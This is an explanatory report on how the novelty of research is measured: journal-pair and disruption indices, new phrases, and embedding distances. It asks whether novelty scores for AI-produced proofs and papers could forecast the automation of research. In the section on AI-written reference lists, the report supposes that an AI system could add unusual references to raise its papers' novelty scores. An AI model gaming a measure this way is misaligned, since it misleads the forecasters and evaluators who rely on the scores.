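# Measuring How Far AI Research Goes Beyond Prior Work, and Whether It Forecasts the Automation of Research

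## What novelty relative to prior art means, and why forecasters would measure it

A research result is novel to the extent that its content was not already known. Researchers who study science have built measures of novelty to compare human papers, and patent offices judge it before they grant a patent. Now that AI systems produce proofs, hypotheses and whole papers, people apply similar measures to machine output. Forecasters might also use these measures as a sign of how soon AI will do research on its own.

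An episode from October 2025 shows the main difficulty. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks each one "open" or "solved". On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it twenty years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bubeck's colleague Mark Sellke reported ten such problems "listed as open", and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then amplified the news. Weil's post, quoted in Olson (2025), *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called them "previously unsolved" problems, but all ten solutions were already in print. Bloom replied, according to The Decoder, that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a solution.

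The ten solutions were already in the literature but missing from Bloom's list, and the dispute was over which of the two to judge novelty against. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) later explained that "open" roughly indicates that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. The episode is little evidence of what AI can do today. By August 2026 AI systems had solved famous Erdős problems that really had been open, among them the unit distance conjecture, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls those solutions a watershed. But the question of what a result is new *relative to* arises as much for famous problems as for obscure ones.

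### Prior art and the reference pool

Prior art, a term from patent law, is everything publicly known before a given date, including forgotten journal articles in any language and old web pages. It is the standard for judging whether a result is new. A novelty measure is any procedure, formula, search or rating that turns novelty into a score or a verdict. Because nobody can search all the prior art, a measure compares a result with a reference pool, a set of earlier documents that is always smaller than the prior art. By these definitions, Bloom's "open" label was a rough novelty measure, and its reference pool was whatever he and his visitors had read.

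A paper is therefore novel only relative to some body of prior work, not intrinsically, as Liu and Zhai (2026) state in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an experiment on this point in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*. They had a language model rewrite 95 recent machine-learning papers as seemingly new research proposals, using four increasingly deep levels of disguise. They then gave various automatic novelty checks a disguised proposal and a pool of at most twenty papers. A good check should reject the proposal when the pool includes the original paper and accept the same text when it doesn't.

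In practice, the pool of prior work used for comparison is often small. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) describes a system that writes scientific laws. A model then judged the laws' novelty against roughly 66 to 71 retrieved papers, because comparing them with the whole field was not feasible, so the paper calls the scores "qualified novelty estimates". Even careful people can miss prior work. The First Proof project, a test of AI on research mathematics, used problems whose solutions its contributors had never published. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reports that one contributor, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, had overlooked a partial proof of his problem on an archived copy of his own website. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, conclude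 that almost every measure captures only local novelty, because no universal base of knowledge exists.

An incomplete pool can only make a result look more novel than it is, because a missing document may contain something similar. Finding nothing similar in the pool therefore gives an upper limit on novelty, which further searching can lower but not raise.

### Four choices behind every measure

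Anyone who builds a novelty measure has to choose which unit to compare. Zhao and Zhang's review covers measures that use keywords, sentences, named entities such as genes or methods, and pairs of journals in a paper's reference list. Liu and colleagues argue for using single claims, because most papers, including very novel ones, are not new in everything they contribute. The builder must also choose the pool of documents to compare against and a cut-off date, after which documents no longer count as earlier work.

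The last component is the distance function, the rule that determines how far apart two units are. A crude one checks whether the same phrase occurs in both. Others use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A third kind relies on an LLM judge, a language model asked to rate or rule on novelty. Liu and colleagues, for example, have one grade from 1 to 5 how fully an earlier claim covers a new one. The choice of function can determine whether a result counts as new, as Erdős problem 515 illustrates. The problem concerns integrals of a certain kind of complex function. The paper that settles it treats a more general class of functions in different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. Bubeck and colleagues note that an ordinary web search would have had great trouble finding it. A measure that counts shared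 words would probably have scored a solution to problem 515 as new, even if the pool of prior work had included that paper.

An invented example illustrates all four choices. Suppose that in June 2026 an AI system writes a paper reporting that seaweed extract halves the water that potted basil needs. A first measure compares whole papers with whole papers. Its pool is English-language journals, its cut-off is January 2026, when the system's training data ended, and its distance function counts shared words. No paper in the pool is close, so the verdict is "new". The table changes one setting at a time and keeps the others fixed.

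| Choice changed | New setting | Earlier document that now matches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | None | New |
| Unit | Single claims | A 2019 journal survey of herb growing, with the same sentence among forty other findings | Already known |
| Pool | Journals plus gardening newsletters | A 1994 newsletter article in nearly the same words | Already known |
| Cut-off date | June 2026 | An April 2026 journal article in nearly the same words | Already known |
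| Distance function | Similarity of meaning | A 2011 journal article on "algal biostimulants" and "irrigation demand in *Ocimum basilicum*" | Already known |

The basil paper is the same in every row. If the builder had chosen pairs of cited journals as the unit, the verdict would have depended on whether anyone had ever cited a seaweed journal alongside a herb journal, and the comparison would not have included the finding about water.

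The choice of cut-off date matters because it determines what a measurement of novelty shows. A cut-off on the day of publication shows whether the result was already known, while forecasters can use a cut-off at the end of the system's training data to check whether the system could have copied it. An experiment Bubeck ran in August 2025 shows the difference. A recent paper had asked how large a step gradient descent, the basic method for minimising a function, can take while the successive values of the function still trace a convex curve. The first version of the paper proved that steps up to 1/*L* are safe, where *L* measures how sharply the function's slope can change, and that steps above 1.75/*L* are not. The second version proved that all steps up to 1.75/*L* are safe. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version, and in under eighteen minutes the model produced a correct proof for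 steps up to 1.5/*L*. This result was not novel relative to the prior art of August 2025, because the second version had already proved more, but it was a real advance on what the model had been given. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) raises a purer form of the experiment, which would train a model only on mathematics up to some date and compare its discoveries with the ones humans went on to make.

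### What novelty is not

Novelty is distinct from correctness, significance and autonomy, though people discussing AI research tend to confuse them. A result can score high on one of these and low on another.

Novelty is separate from correctness. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that they had wondered about for years. After several faulty attempts, it produced an elegant and valid proof of one half of the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier, including the same proof, so GPT-5's result was correct but not new. The opposite case is much more common and attracts less notice. A botched proof is usually new because nobody has had reason to publish it, so a measure of novelty that ignores correctness will reward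 errors. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports separate counts of correct and new answers from a Google system run on 700 "open" Erdős problems. Of 200 answers the researchers could grade, 63 were technically correct, 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős had meant, and only 4 of the 13 seemed to be new.

Significance is how much a result matters to its field. Zhao and Zhang give the example of Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity were new in 1865 but went unappreciated for 34 years. They conclude that a measure of novelty should describe only how a work relates to existing knowledge, not its later influence. But the machine-learning conference ICLR asked its reviewers in 2022 and 2023 to rate "novelty and significance" together, which produces a score close to an overall judgment of the paper. Liu and Zhai took the papers on which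 reviewers agreed most strongly, at the top and bottom of the scale, and found that the rating matched the decision to accept or reject in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty.

Autonomy is the share of the work, from choosing the question to checking the answer, that the AI did without people. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) grades it separately from significance, with three levels of autonomy, from primarily human to essentially autonomous, and five levels of significance, from "negligible novelty" to "landmark breakthrough". The group's system solved Erdős problem 652 essentially autonomously, but the solution had negligible novelty. Two other papers reached publication grade, but people did most of the work on them. The scheme is sensible, but its lowest two levels of significance are defined by novelty, so it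 doesn't fully separate novelty from significance. The group also puts a paper in the top class of autonomy even though humans posed its questions, and someone forecasting the end of human involvement would surely want to count choosing the question as part of the work.

A proof of an open problem is a new result by definition, but it may contain no new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small tweak of existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts can need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged old one. A proof that is new when compared with prior theorems may therefore not be new when compared with prior techniques.

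### The forecasting idea

Research automation means AI systems doing the work of human researchers. One can measure it by the share of research tasks that AI performs, or by how much AI speeds up research. The share can be high while the speed-up is modest, for example if AI does nine out of ten tasks but the research still has to wait for a person to do the tenth.

The case for tracking novelty starts from that tenth task. Research involves many kinds of work, such as reading the literature, writing code, running experiments and checking results, and AI has not taken them all on at once. If producing new ideas is the last to be automated, people will remain indispensable for as long as AI output only recombines published work, however much of the rest they hand over. A rise in measured novelty towards the level of good human work would then show that this last obstacle is disappearing, giving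 forecasters warning before research is automated.

Novelty also appeals as a test because an exam score may only show that the questions were in the model's training data. RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) notes that a novel prediction, by definition, cannot come straight out of a model's training data, but warns that "novel" and "useful" are fuzzy and subjective words. Outsiders can also measure novelty by scoring published proofs and papers, without access to a company's internal records.

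The argument depends heavily on the assumption that ideas come last, which a later section tests. Even if that is true, a novelty score is useful for forecasting only if it is a leading indicator, a quantity that reliably changes before the event it is used to forecast. To be one, it must meet four conditions.

**Validity.** The score must rise because the work is more novel, not because it is longer or more polished. For measures that give a verdict, two rates summarise validity. The catch rate is the share of non-novel work that the measure correctly identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of novel work that it wrongly calls already known. Both are needed, because a check that calls everything already known has a perfect catch rate. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the false-alarm rate from the catch rate, which gives such a check a score of zero. A forecaster also needs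 measured novelty to move with research automation. This is hard to verify because the full automation of research would happen only once, whereas economists can check a recession indicator against many past recessions. Any track record therefore has to come from partial cases, such as single fields or tasks.

**Stability over time.** The same piece of work should get the same score next year, or a trend in the scores may reflect a change in the measurement rather than in the research. This is a concern with LLM judges. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) showed judges pairs of research ideas and varied the wording of the instructions. Adding that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not could change a judge's verdict on more than half of the same pairs. A forecaster who updated the prompt or the judge model halfway through a series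 could cause a jump in the scores even if the research hadn't changed.

**Lead time.** The score must change early enough for someone to act on it, and waiting for a reliable score reduces the time left to act. In the Erdős study with Gemini, Feng and colleagues at one stage counted nine novel autonomous solutions. The count fell to four as they searched further and consulted outside experts, and some of the corrections came only after they had made the work public. The events being forecast can also happen quickly. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. The best model solved 3% and the others solved none. By the end of October, OpenAI had released more than 700 proofs. These settled many of the 68 problems at once, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

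**Resistance to gaming.** The score must keep its meaning after people start to care about it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, applies Goodhart's law to mathematics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He expects AI to make the problem worse, partly because generative models are optimised to produce answers that look good, which makes them unusually good at finding where a measure differs from the thing it stands for, and partly because the industry's finances reward achievements that are easy to quote. Tao also notes that successes get announced but failures do not, and that the number of attempts, the human help and the overlap with earlier literature often go undisclosed. Even if every result were honest, a company could raise its count of novel results by trying more problems and publishing only the successes.

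## Measures built from citations

Many novelty measures use only the works a paper cites, not what it claims. They are based on the theory that new ideas are mostly new combinations of old ones. If a paper cites both seaweed biology and urban planning, it probably combines knowledge from the two fields, and if hardly anyone has cited them together before, the combination may be new. A computer can run this check on millions of papers without interpreting their text, so a forecaster could track such a score over decades.

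### Rare pairs of journals

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) applied an influential measure to 17.9 million papers. The measure takes every pair of references in a paper and records the journals in which the two cited works appeared, so a paper with 30 references yields 435 journal pairs.

Simply counting how often a pair occurs would mislead, because two large journals often turn up together just because so many papers cite each of them. Uzzi and colleagues therefore estimated what chance alone would produce. They had a computer swap the links in the real citation network at random. Every paper kept the same number of references and the same number of citations received, with the same spread over time, but who cited whom was otherwise arbitrary. The shuffled networks give an expected count for each pair of journals and a standard deviation, the typical amount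 by which the count varies from one shuffle to the next. The pair's score is then

*z* = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

Suppose a pair of journals occurs 5 times in a year's papers, while the shuffled networks contain it 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Its *z* is −3, so the pair is rarer than expected by chance. In the real data for 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a *z* of 21.55 with *Experientia*, a very common combination, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

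Uzzi and colleagues summarized each paper's list of *z* scores with two numbers. The median measures how conventional the paper's combinations typically are. The 10th percentile, the value that a tenth of its pairs fall below, measures how unusual its strangest combinations are. A paper has high "tail novelty" if its 10th percentile is below zero. About 41% of papers from the 1980s and 1990s had high tail novelty, but fewer than 4% had a median below zero, which means that at least half of their combinations were unusual.

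The group then looked at which papers became hits, meaning the 5% with the most citations eight years after publication. The table gives the number of hits per 100 papers published from 1990 to 2000.

| | High tail novelty | Low tail novelty |
|---|---|---|
| **Median more conventional than most papers'** | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| **Median less conventional than most papers'** | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Papers that added a few unusual combinations to a very familiar base were cited most. This suggests that they were significant, or at least popular, but it doesn't show that the unusual combinations contained new ideas.

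Forecasters would also have trouble comparing *z* scores across years. Half of all papers had a median *z* score above 69.0 in the 1980s and above 99.5 in the 1990s. Part of the rise may reflect a growing literature. If the number of papers doubles and citing habits stay the same, the observed and expected counts both double, but the standard deviation grows by only about 40%, so every score moves further from zero.

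Lee, Walsh and Wang (2014), in *Creativity in scientific teams*, replaced the shuffled networks with a formula that takes far less computing. They pool all the journal pairs in a year's papers and calculate

commonness = (pairs joining journals A and B × all pairs) / (pairs containing A × pairs containing B)

The commonness of a pair of journals is its observed count divided by the count expected if journals paired up independently. If the pool holds a million pairs, of which 10,000 contain journal A and 2,000 contain journal B, the expected count is 20. If A and B occur together 5 times, their commonness is 0.25. A paper's score starts from the 10th percentile of its commonness values, which is less noisy than the value for its rarest pair. Lee and colleagues take the natural logarithm and reverse the sign, so a higher score means more novelty. A 10th percentile of 0.25 gives a score of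 about 1.39. Because commonness is a ratio, it does not grow automatically with the literature as *z* does.

They applied the score to 1,493 papers whose authors had answered a survey about their projects. Novelty rose with team size up to a point and then fell, whereas the chance of reaching the top 1% for citations kept rising. This difference indicates that novelty and impact are not the same thing.

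### First-time pairs and distant references

Because a rare pair of journals may have been cited together before, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, counted only pairs that no paper had cited together since 1980, where their search began. They gave more weight to pairs that were harder to make, judging the difficulty by which other journals each had been cited with in the previous three years.

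Their illustration uses five journals. The first two have never appeared together in a reference list. Papers have cited the first journal three times with the third and five times with the fifth, and the second journal six times with the third, twice with the fourth and three times with the fifth. The cosine similarity of these two sets of counts, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, is about 0.81. The new pair would add 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 to a paper's score. If the two journals had never been cited with any of the same journals, the pair would add 1. A paper's novelty score is the sum of these values for all its new pairs.

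One example is a 2001 paper by Peter Klein's group, which found that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme involved in controlling genes. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, including some that joined the journal *Gene Expression* to psychiatry journals. Their combined score was 6.89, which put the paper in the top 1% of its field. Of the papers published in 2001, 89% scored zero because they had no new pairs.

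Wang and colleagues followed the papers' citations for 15 years. Compared with papers that scored zero for novelty, the most novel 1% in each field had 57% higher odds of becoming one of the field's top 1% most cited. They also had 15% higher odds of landing in the bottom tenth rather than the middle. In the first couple of years, the highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top-cited, and their advantage appeared only in the fourth year. Using early citation counts to measure novelty would therefore have underrated these papers.

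The score itself also relies partly on hindsight. To screen out trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues dropped the less-cited half of all journals and counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years, so the final score cannot be computed on the day a paper appears.

Treating a journal as a single area of knowledge is crude, since some journals publish on nearly everything. Shibayama, Yin and Matsumoto (2021), in *Measuring novelty in science with word embedding*, compared the cited works themselves. Their method turns each reference's title into an embedding by averaging the embeddings of its words. It calculates the distance between every two references as one minus their cosine similarity. A typical paper in their data had 32 references and so about 500 distances. The paper's novelty is a high percentile of these distances, or the largest one.

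Taking the largest distance worked best with titles. Researchers rated how new their own work was in 321 biomedical papers, and the largest distance correlated with their ratings at 0.17, compared with 0.065 for the median distance. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. The score was almost unrelated to whether a paper offered a new method (0.038). If the same holds in machine learning, that would be a serious gap, because methods are often the main contribution there.

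The score is practical because anyone can compute it from a paper's reference list and a public set of embeddings. But because it uses only those inputs, it doesn't compare the paper's findings with prior work. If someone republished an old paper in new words with the same references, the copy would get exactly the same score as the original. It would probably also get nearly the same score as the original on Lee and colleagues' measure, because how common a journal pair is seldom changes quickly. Wang and colleagues' measure would give the copy zero, but only because the original had already used the same pairs. A copy with different references could score highly again.

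### The disruption index

The disruption index uses the citations a paper receives as well as the ones it makes. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it in 2017, and Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, applied it to tens of millions of papers, patents and software projects. The idea is that a disruptive paper takes attention away from the work it built on. Later authors cite it and no longer bother with its predecessors. The index is

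*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *n*ⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *n*ₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The result ranges from −1, when all of these later papers cite both the paper and at least one of its references, to 1, when they all cite the paper but none of its references.

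Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both the paper and its references, and 120 cite only its references. Then *D* = (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 120) = 40/200 = 0.2, which is mildly disruptive.

Wu and colleagues contrast two famous physics papers with similar numbers of citations. Most later work that cites Per Bak's paper on self-organised criticality, a theory of how systems drift towards a point of sudden change, does so without citing its predecessors. Later work almost always cites the second paper, a 1995 study of Bose–Einstein condensation (a state in which atoms behave as one) in sodium, together with its predecessors. The sodium paper scores −0.55, although it contributed to a Nobel Prize.

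A paper's index can also fall just because it cites more. Suppose the invented paper above had included some extra background references but was otherwise the same. Ten of the 60 papers that cited it but none of its original references also cite one of the additions, so they move to the second group. Another 200 papers cite the additions but not the paper. The index falls to (50 − 30) / (50 + 30 + 320) = 0.05. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found this pattern across 47 million papers. The average index fell steeply as reference lists grew, turned negative at about 11 references, reached its lowest point near 30 and then stayed close to zero. Reference lists have lengthened over time, which makes the reported decline in disruption since 1945 harder to interpret.

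Huang and Xie propose comparing a paper with one reference at a time and averaging the results. This version separated Nobel-winning papers from ordinary ones better than the original did. It also rated large teams as more disruptive than small ones, reversing Wu and colleagues' finding.

Lingfei Wu, who led the earlier study, replied in the same month with two colleagues in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They point out that a little-cited reference can almost never produce a negative score. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 150, the score for that pair is (850 − 150) / 1,000 = 0.7 even when every paper that cites the reference also cites the paper. Most reference lists contain many little-cited works, which raises the average. The sodium paper's score rises from −0.55 on the original index to +0.61 on the new one. Of 511 Nobel-winning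 papers, 107 had a negative score on the original index, and 106 of those became positive on the new one.

Lin and colleagues' objection to the replacement is convincing. Their claim that the original index shows no consistent trend with the length of the reference list among teams of equal size is harder to accept, because Huang and Xie found the same fall in randomly shuffled networks. No paper in those networks is really disruptive, so the formula itself must cause at least some of the fall.

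The Nobel papers show why disruption is a poor measure of novelty. About a fifth of them score below zero because later authors kept citing the earlier work, which does not make the papers' results less new.

### Comparing the scores with researchers' judgments

In March 2026, Shibayama, Wu and colleagues presented the broadest test of novelty measures against the judgment of people who know the papers, in *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*. They asked researchers about a paper each had published a few years earlier and received 2,226 replies, a response rate of 9.3%. Respondents said whether their paper had created, discovered or explained something nobody had previously reported, as opposed to improving on earlier work. The group counted a paper as novel if the respondent claimed at least one of the three.

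They compared the answers with seven measures. Two were Lee and colleagues' measure based on journal pairs and the 2021 measure of distance between references. Three measured new phrases in the text, new combinations of phrases, and how often later papers reused the new phrases. The other two were the disruption index and text distance, which compares an embedding of the whole paper with those of earlier papers.

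The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1.17 means that when a paper's score rises by one standard deviation within its field, the odds that the author calls the paper novel rise by 17%. If the score were unrelated to whether the author calls the paper novel, the odds ratio would be 1.

The second column comes from a separate test, in which the group matched papers by Nobel laureates with other papers from the same year, journal and, where possible, subfield. In this column, the odds ratio shows how strongly a measure distinguishes the laureates' papers from the matched ones.

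| Measure | Odds ratio, author survey | Odds ratio, Nobel test |
|---|---|---|
| Rare journal pairs | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| Text distance from earlier papers | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| New phrases | 1.13 | 2.52 |
| New combinations of phrases | 1.13 | 5.60 |
| Later reuse of new phrases | 1.11 | 2.72 |

In the Nobel test, distance between references had an odds ratio of 2.23, and disruption had the highest at 6.72. But measures that rely on later papers, as disruption does, showed no clear advantage in the author survey. The results probably differ because Nobel Prizes are awarded for importance as well as novelty, and disruption depends on how later researchers treated the work. Shibayama and colleagues call prize-winning a weak proxy for novelty. The author survey measures novelty more directly, but authors have an interest in calling their own work new, and those who answered may not be representative.

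Small differences in how a measure works can greatly change its odds ratio. Uzzi and colleagues' version of the journal-pair score had an odds ratio of 1.06. An alternative version of text distance had 1.07, compared with 1.33 for the version in the table. Both 1.06 and 1.07 are statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

Results from other tests differ on which citation measure is best. In an earlier survey covering 1,871 Japanese papers, *Introducing a novelty indicator for scientific research*, Matsumoto, Shibayama and colleagues found that authors' judgments agreed to some extent with a score for combinations of references. Zhao and Zhang report a comparison in which Uzzi and colleagues' score agreed with expert ratings of biomedical papers, but Wang and colleagues' score did not. They also report a study that found that Uzzi and colleagues' score overlapped with interdisciplinarity.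 Papers that cite two distant fields are often interdisciplinary, but not necessarily new.

Citation measures can badly misjudge individual papers. *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text* (Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, 2023) lists scores for 18 Nobel-winning papers. Fifteen score zero on Wang and colleagues' measure, including papers on the positron, the transistor and the scanning tunnelling microscope. On Uzzi and colleagues' measure, 13 of the 18 have no tail novelty. Arts and colleagues chose these examples to promote their own text-based measures, and many of the papers are much older than those the citation measures were built on. Even so, a discovery can be entirely new without an unusual reference list, since someone who finds a new particle may cite the same journals as other physicists.

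### Averages and single papers

An odds ratio of about 1.2 provides a little information about whether a paper is novel. Suppose half of all papers are novel, so the odds are 1 to 1. A paper that scores one standard deviation above average on the measure then has odds of 1.2 to 1, which is a 55% chance of being novel. At two standard deviations above average, which only about one paper in forty reaches, the chance is still just 59%.

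Averaging helps because random errors cancel out. With an odds ratio of 1.2, novel papers score about 0.18 standard deviations higher than the rest on average. The two groups' scores overlap almost completely, but with 10,000 papers in each group, the difference between their averages would be clear. Shibayama and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures only in aggregate.

A forecaster has a harder task, because they must compare this year's papers with last year's, and both groups mix novel papers with others. If the share of novel papers rose from 50% to 60%, the average score would rise by only about 0.018 standard deviations. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 50,000 papers a year, and a single AI system may produce far fewer.

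Averaging also does not remove an error that all the papers share. If one group of papers cites more widely than another for reasons unrelated to novelty, its average score will be higher no matter how many papers the sample includes.

### Reference lists written by AI

This problem is acute for papers written by AI, because the system chooses its own reference list. A human author's list is an imperfect record of what the author read. Zhao and Zhang's review describes a few interviews in which even researchers who had written landmark papers on the measurement of science said that the works they cited played only a minimal part in the origin of their ideas. A language model can take an idea from its training data, write the paper, and then cite whatever a search tool returns. The list would then reflect the search tool more than the source of the idea.

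If an AI system's search tool covers every field equally well, the system's papers would cite distant journals more often than human specialists' papers do, and would score as more novel even if the ideas were the same. An upgrade to the tool could raise the scores of every later paper. The system could also add a few unusual references to raise its papers' scores.

Coverage is also a problem. The 2026 author survey covered natural science, medicine and engineering, but not mathematics or computer science, where much AI research takes place. Wu and colleagues found that their results did not hold in computing and some engineering fields, where researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings that the journal database left out. Many AI proofs would have no usable score, because Huang and Xie exclude papers with fewer than five indexed references and a bare computer-checked proof may cite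 nothing.

Disruption also can't be computed until later work has cited the paper. Arts and colleagues count citations for five years, so a paper from December 2026 would get its score at the end of 2031. Lin and colleagues waited at least ten years for the scores to settle. A shorter wait means the score is based on fewer citations. By the time scores are available, AI systems may also be writing many of the citing papers. If they habitually cite a work together with its sources, disruption scores will fall for both human and AI research.

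## Measures of distance between texts, and controlled tests of them

Text-based measures compare a paper's wording or content with that of earlier papers, so they do not depend on its reference list and also work on a research proposal or a preprint that nobody has cited yet. The simplest need only a record of when each word first appeared in print. The most elaborate use a language model to compare each claim in a paper with claims in earlier ones. This comes closer to checking whether the content is new, but it costs much more and makes the score depend on the model.

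### New words and unseen word sequences

Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025), in *Beyond Citations*, looked for the first appearance of scientific terms. They built a starting dictionary from publications dated 1666 to 1900, then searched the titles and abstracts of about 75 million later papers. One score counts the new words a paper introduces, such as "photon", and another counts new phrases, such as "optical coherence tomography". Two more count new pairs of words or phrases, such as "carbon" with "nanotube".

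Between 1901 and 2023, these papers introduced about 6 million new words, so at least nine papers in ten introduced none. They also introduced about a billion new pairs of words, or about 13 per paper, so introducing a new pair is usually not a major achievement. The scores also rely partly on hindsight, because terms that occur only once in the whole collection don't count. A new term therefore scores nothing until a second paper uses it.

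Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding* that counting new words also rewards authors for giving a known thing a new name. In the author survey by Shibayama and colleagues, the count of new single words in a paper was unrelated to whether its authors called it novel (odds ratio 0.99), unlike the count of new phrases.

Researchers who study language models often look for unseen word sequences instead, because a model can't have copied a sequence that never occurs in its training data. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) tested whether such sequences are also creative. The study used two models whose training data is public, so all of it could be searched. For each word in an expression, the software finds the longest run of words just before it that also occurs in the data, and calculates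 how often the word follows that run. If the run occurs 1,000 times and the word follows it 10 times, the word has a probability of 1%. An expression made of improbable words gets a high score.

The group then asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions from short passages of fiction, half of them from the *New Yorker* and half written by models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense on its own and fitted the passage. The odds that a writer found an expression creative nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in its score. But even for the top-scoring quarter of expressions, writers did not find the expression creative in about 91% of ratings. GPT-5's expression about a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" scored very high, but a writer judged that it did not fit its passage. A human author's "Even when you're here, you're not here" had one of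 the lowest scores, yet a writer found it creative.

The 91% sounds worse than it is, because the writers called only about 7% of all expressions novel. A more serious problem for comparing AI with people is that expressions with higher scores were less likely to fit their context in text by the two open models, while human writing showed no such pattern. Research papers are not fiction, but a garbled step in a proof is also a new sequence of words, so it could score high too.

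One remedy is to include quality in the score. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* uses the harmonic mean of the share of unseen sequences and a quality rating:

score = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.2 scores only 0.33, so a model can't do well by producing nonsense. But the combined score can also rise without any gain in originality. In the study's results, larger models scored higher because their writing was better. To tell whether AI output was moving further from prior work, a forecaster would have to track originality and quality separately.

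### Distance to the nearest earlier paper

Embeddings reduce the problem of synonyms, because words used in similar contexts get similar lists of numbers. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on the titles and abstracts of 23 million papers from 1998 to 2018, producing 300 numbers for each of 3.2 million words. They average the embeddings of the words in a paper's title and abstract, then calculate the paper's distance from every earlier paper in the collection, just as the 2021 measure calculated distances between references.

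The novelty score is one of the lowest of these distances, in the simplest case the distance to the nearest earlier paper. A paper that is far from its nearest predecessor is far from all of them. The average distance would be much less useful, because even a copy of an old chemistry paper is far from most scientific papers.

Yin and colleagues compared their scores with about 750 scientists' descriptions of what was new in their own papers. The scores correlated positively with discovering or identifying something new, had almost no correlation with explaining something new, and correlated slightly negatively with creating a new method or material. The group suggests this is because a new molecule or phenomenon often has its own short name, while a new explanation is usually a combination of familiar terms. Nearest-paper distance, like distance between references, may therefore miss much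 of what is new in machine learning, and perhaps in mathematics.

Averaging word embeddings also discards word order. "Inflammation causes depression" and "depression causes inflammation" contain the same words, so their averaged embeddings are identical and the distance between them is zero. Newer embedding models take context into account, and Shibayama and colleagues found that measures built on them agreed better with authors' judgments. In their survey, nearest-paper distance was also higher for papers whose authors said that no active debate on the topic had existed (odds ratio 1.18), but the scores for journal pairs and new phrases were not.

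The embedding model also becomes outdated. Yin and colleagues trained a second model on papers up to 2010 and compared its distances between papers with the number of references those papers shared. The agreement was weaker for more recent papers, probably because they contained words that weren't in the training data. Even the main model leaves out words that occur fewer than five times in the collection, so the newest terms don't affect a paper's score. A forecaster can either keep using the old model or retrain it and recalculate every old score.

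The choice of comparison papers also matters. Arts and colleagues use a similar measure but compare each paper only with papers from the previous five years. A paper that repeats a ten-year-old result could look novel by that measure if nobody had written about the subject since.

### Relative neighbour density

Distances are hard to compare across fields, because papers in some fields use more uniform language and so lie closer together. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, therefore compare an idea's surroundings with those of its neighbours. Their method, relative neighbour density, has four steps:

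1. Turn the idea into an embedding and find the 100 nearest papers.
2. Calculate the idea's average distance from its 50 nearest papers.
3. Do the same for each of the 100 neighbours, using the 50 papers nearest to that neighbour.
4. Score the idea by the percentage of neighbours whose average is no larger than its own.

Suppose an idea in a crowded medical field has an average distance of 0.20, and 90 of its 100 neighbours have averages of 0.20 or less, so it scores 90. Another idea, in a sparser part of computer science, has an average of 0.30, but only 40 of its 100 neighbours have averages of 0.30 or less, so it scores 40. Ranking by average distance alone would have placed the second idea as more novel.

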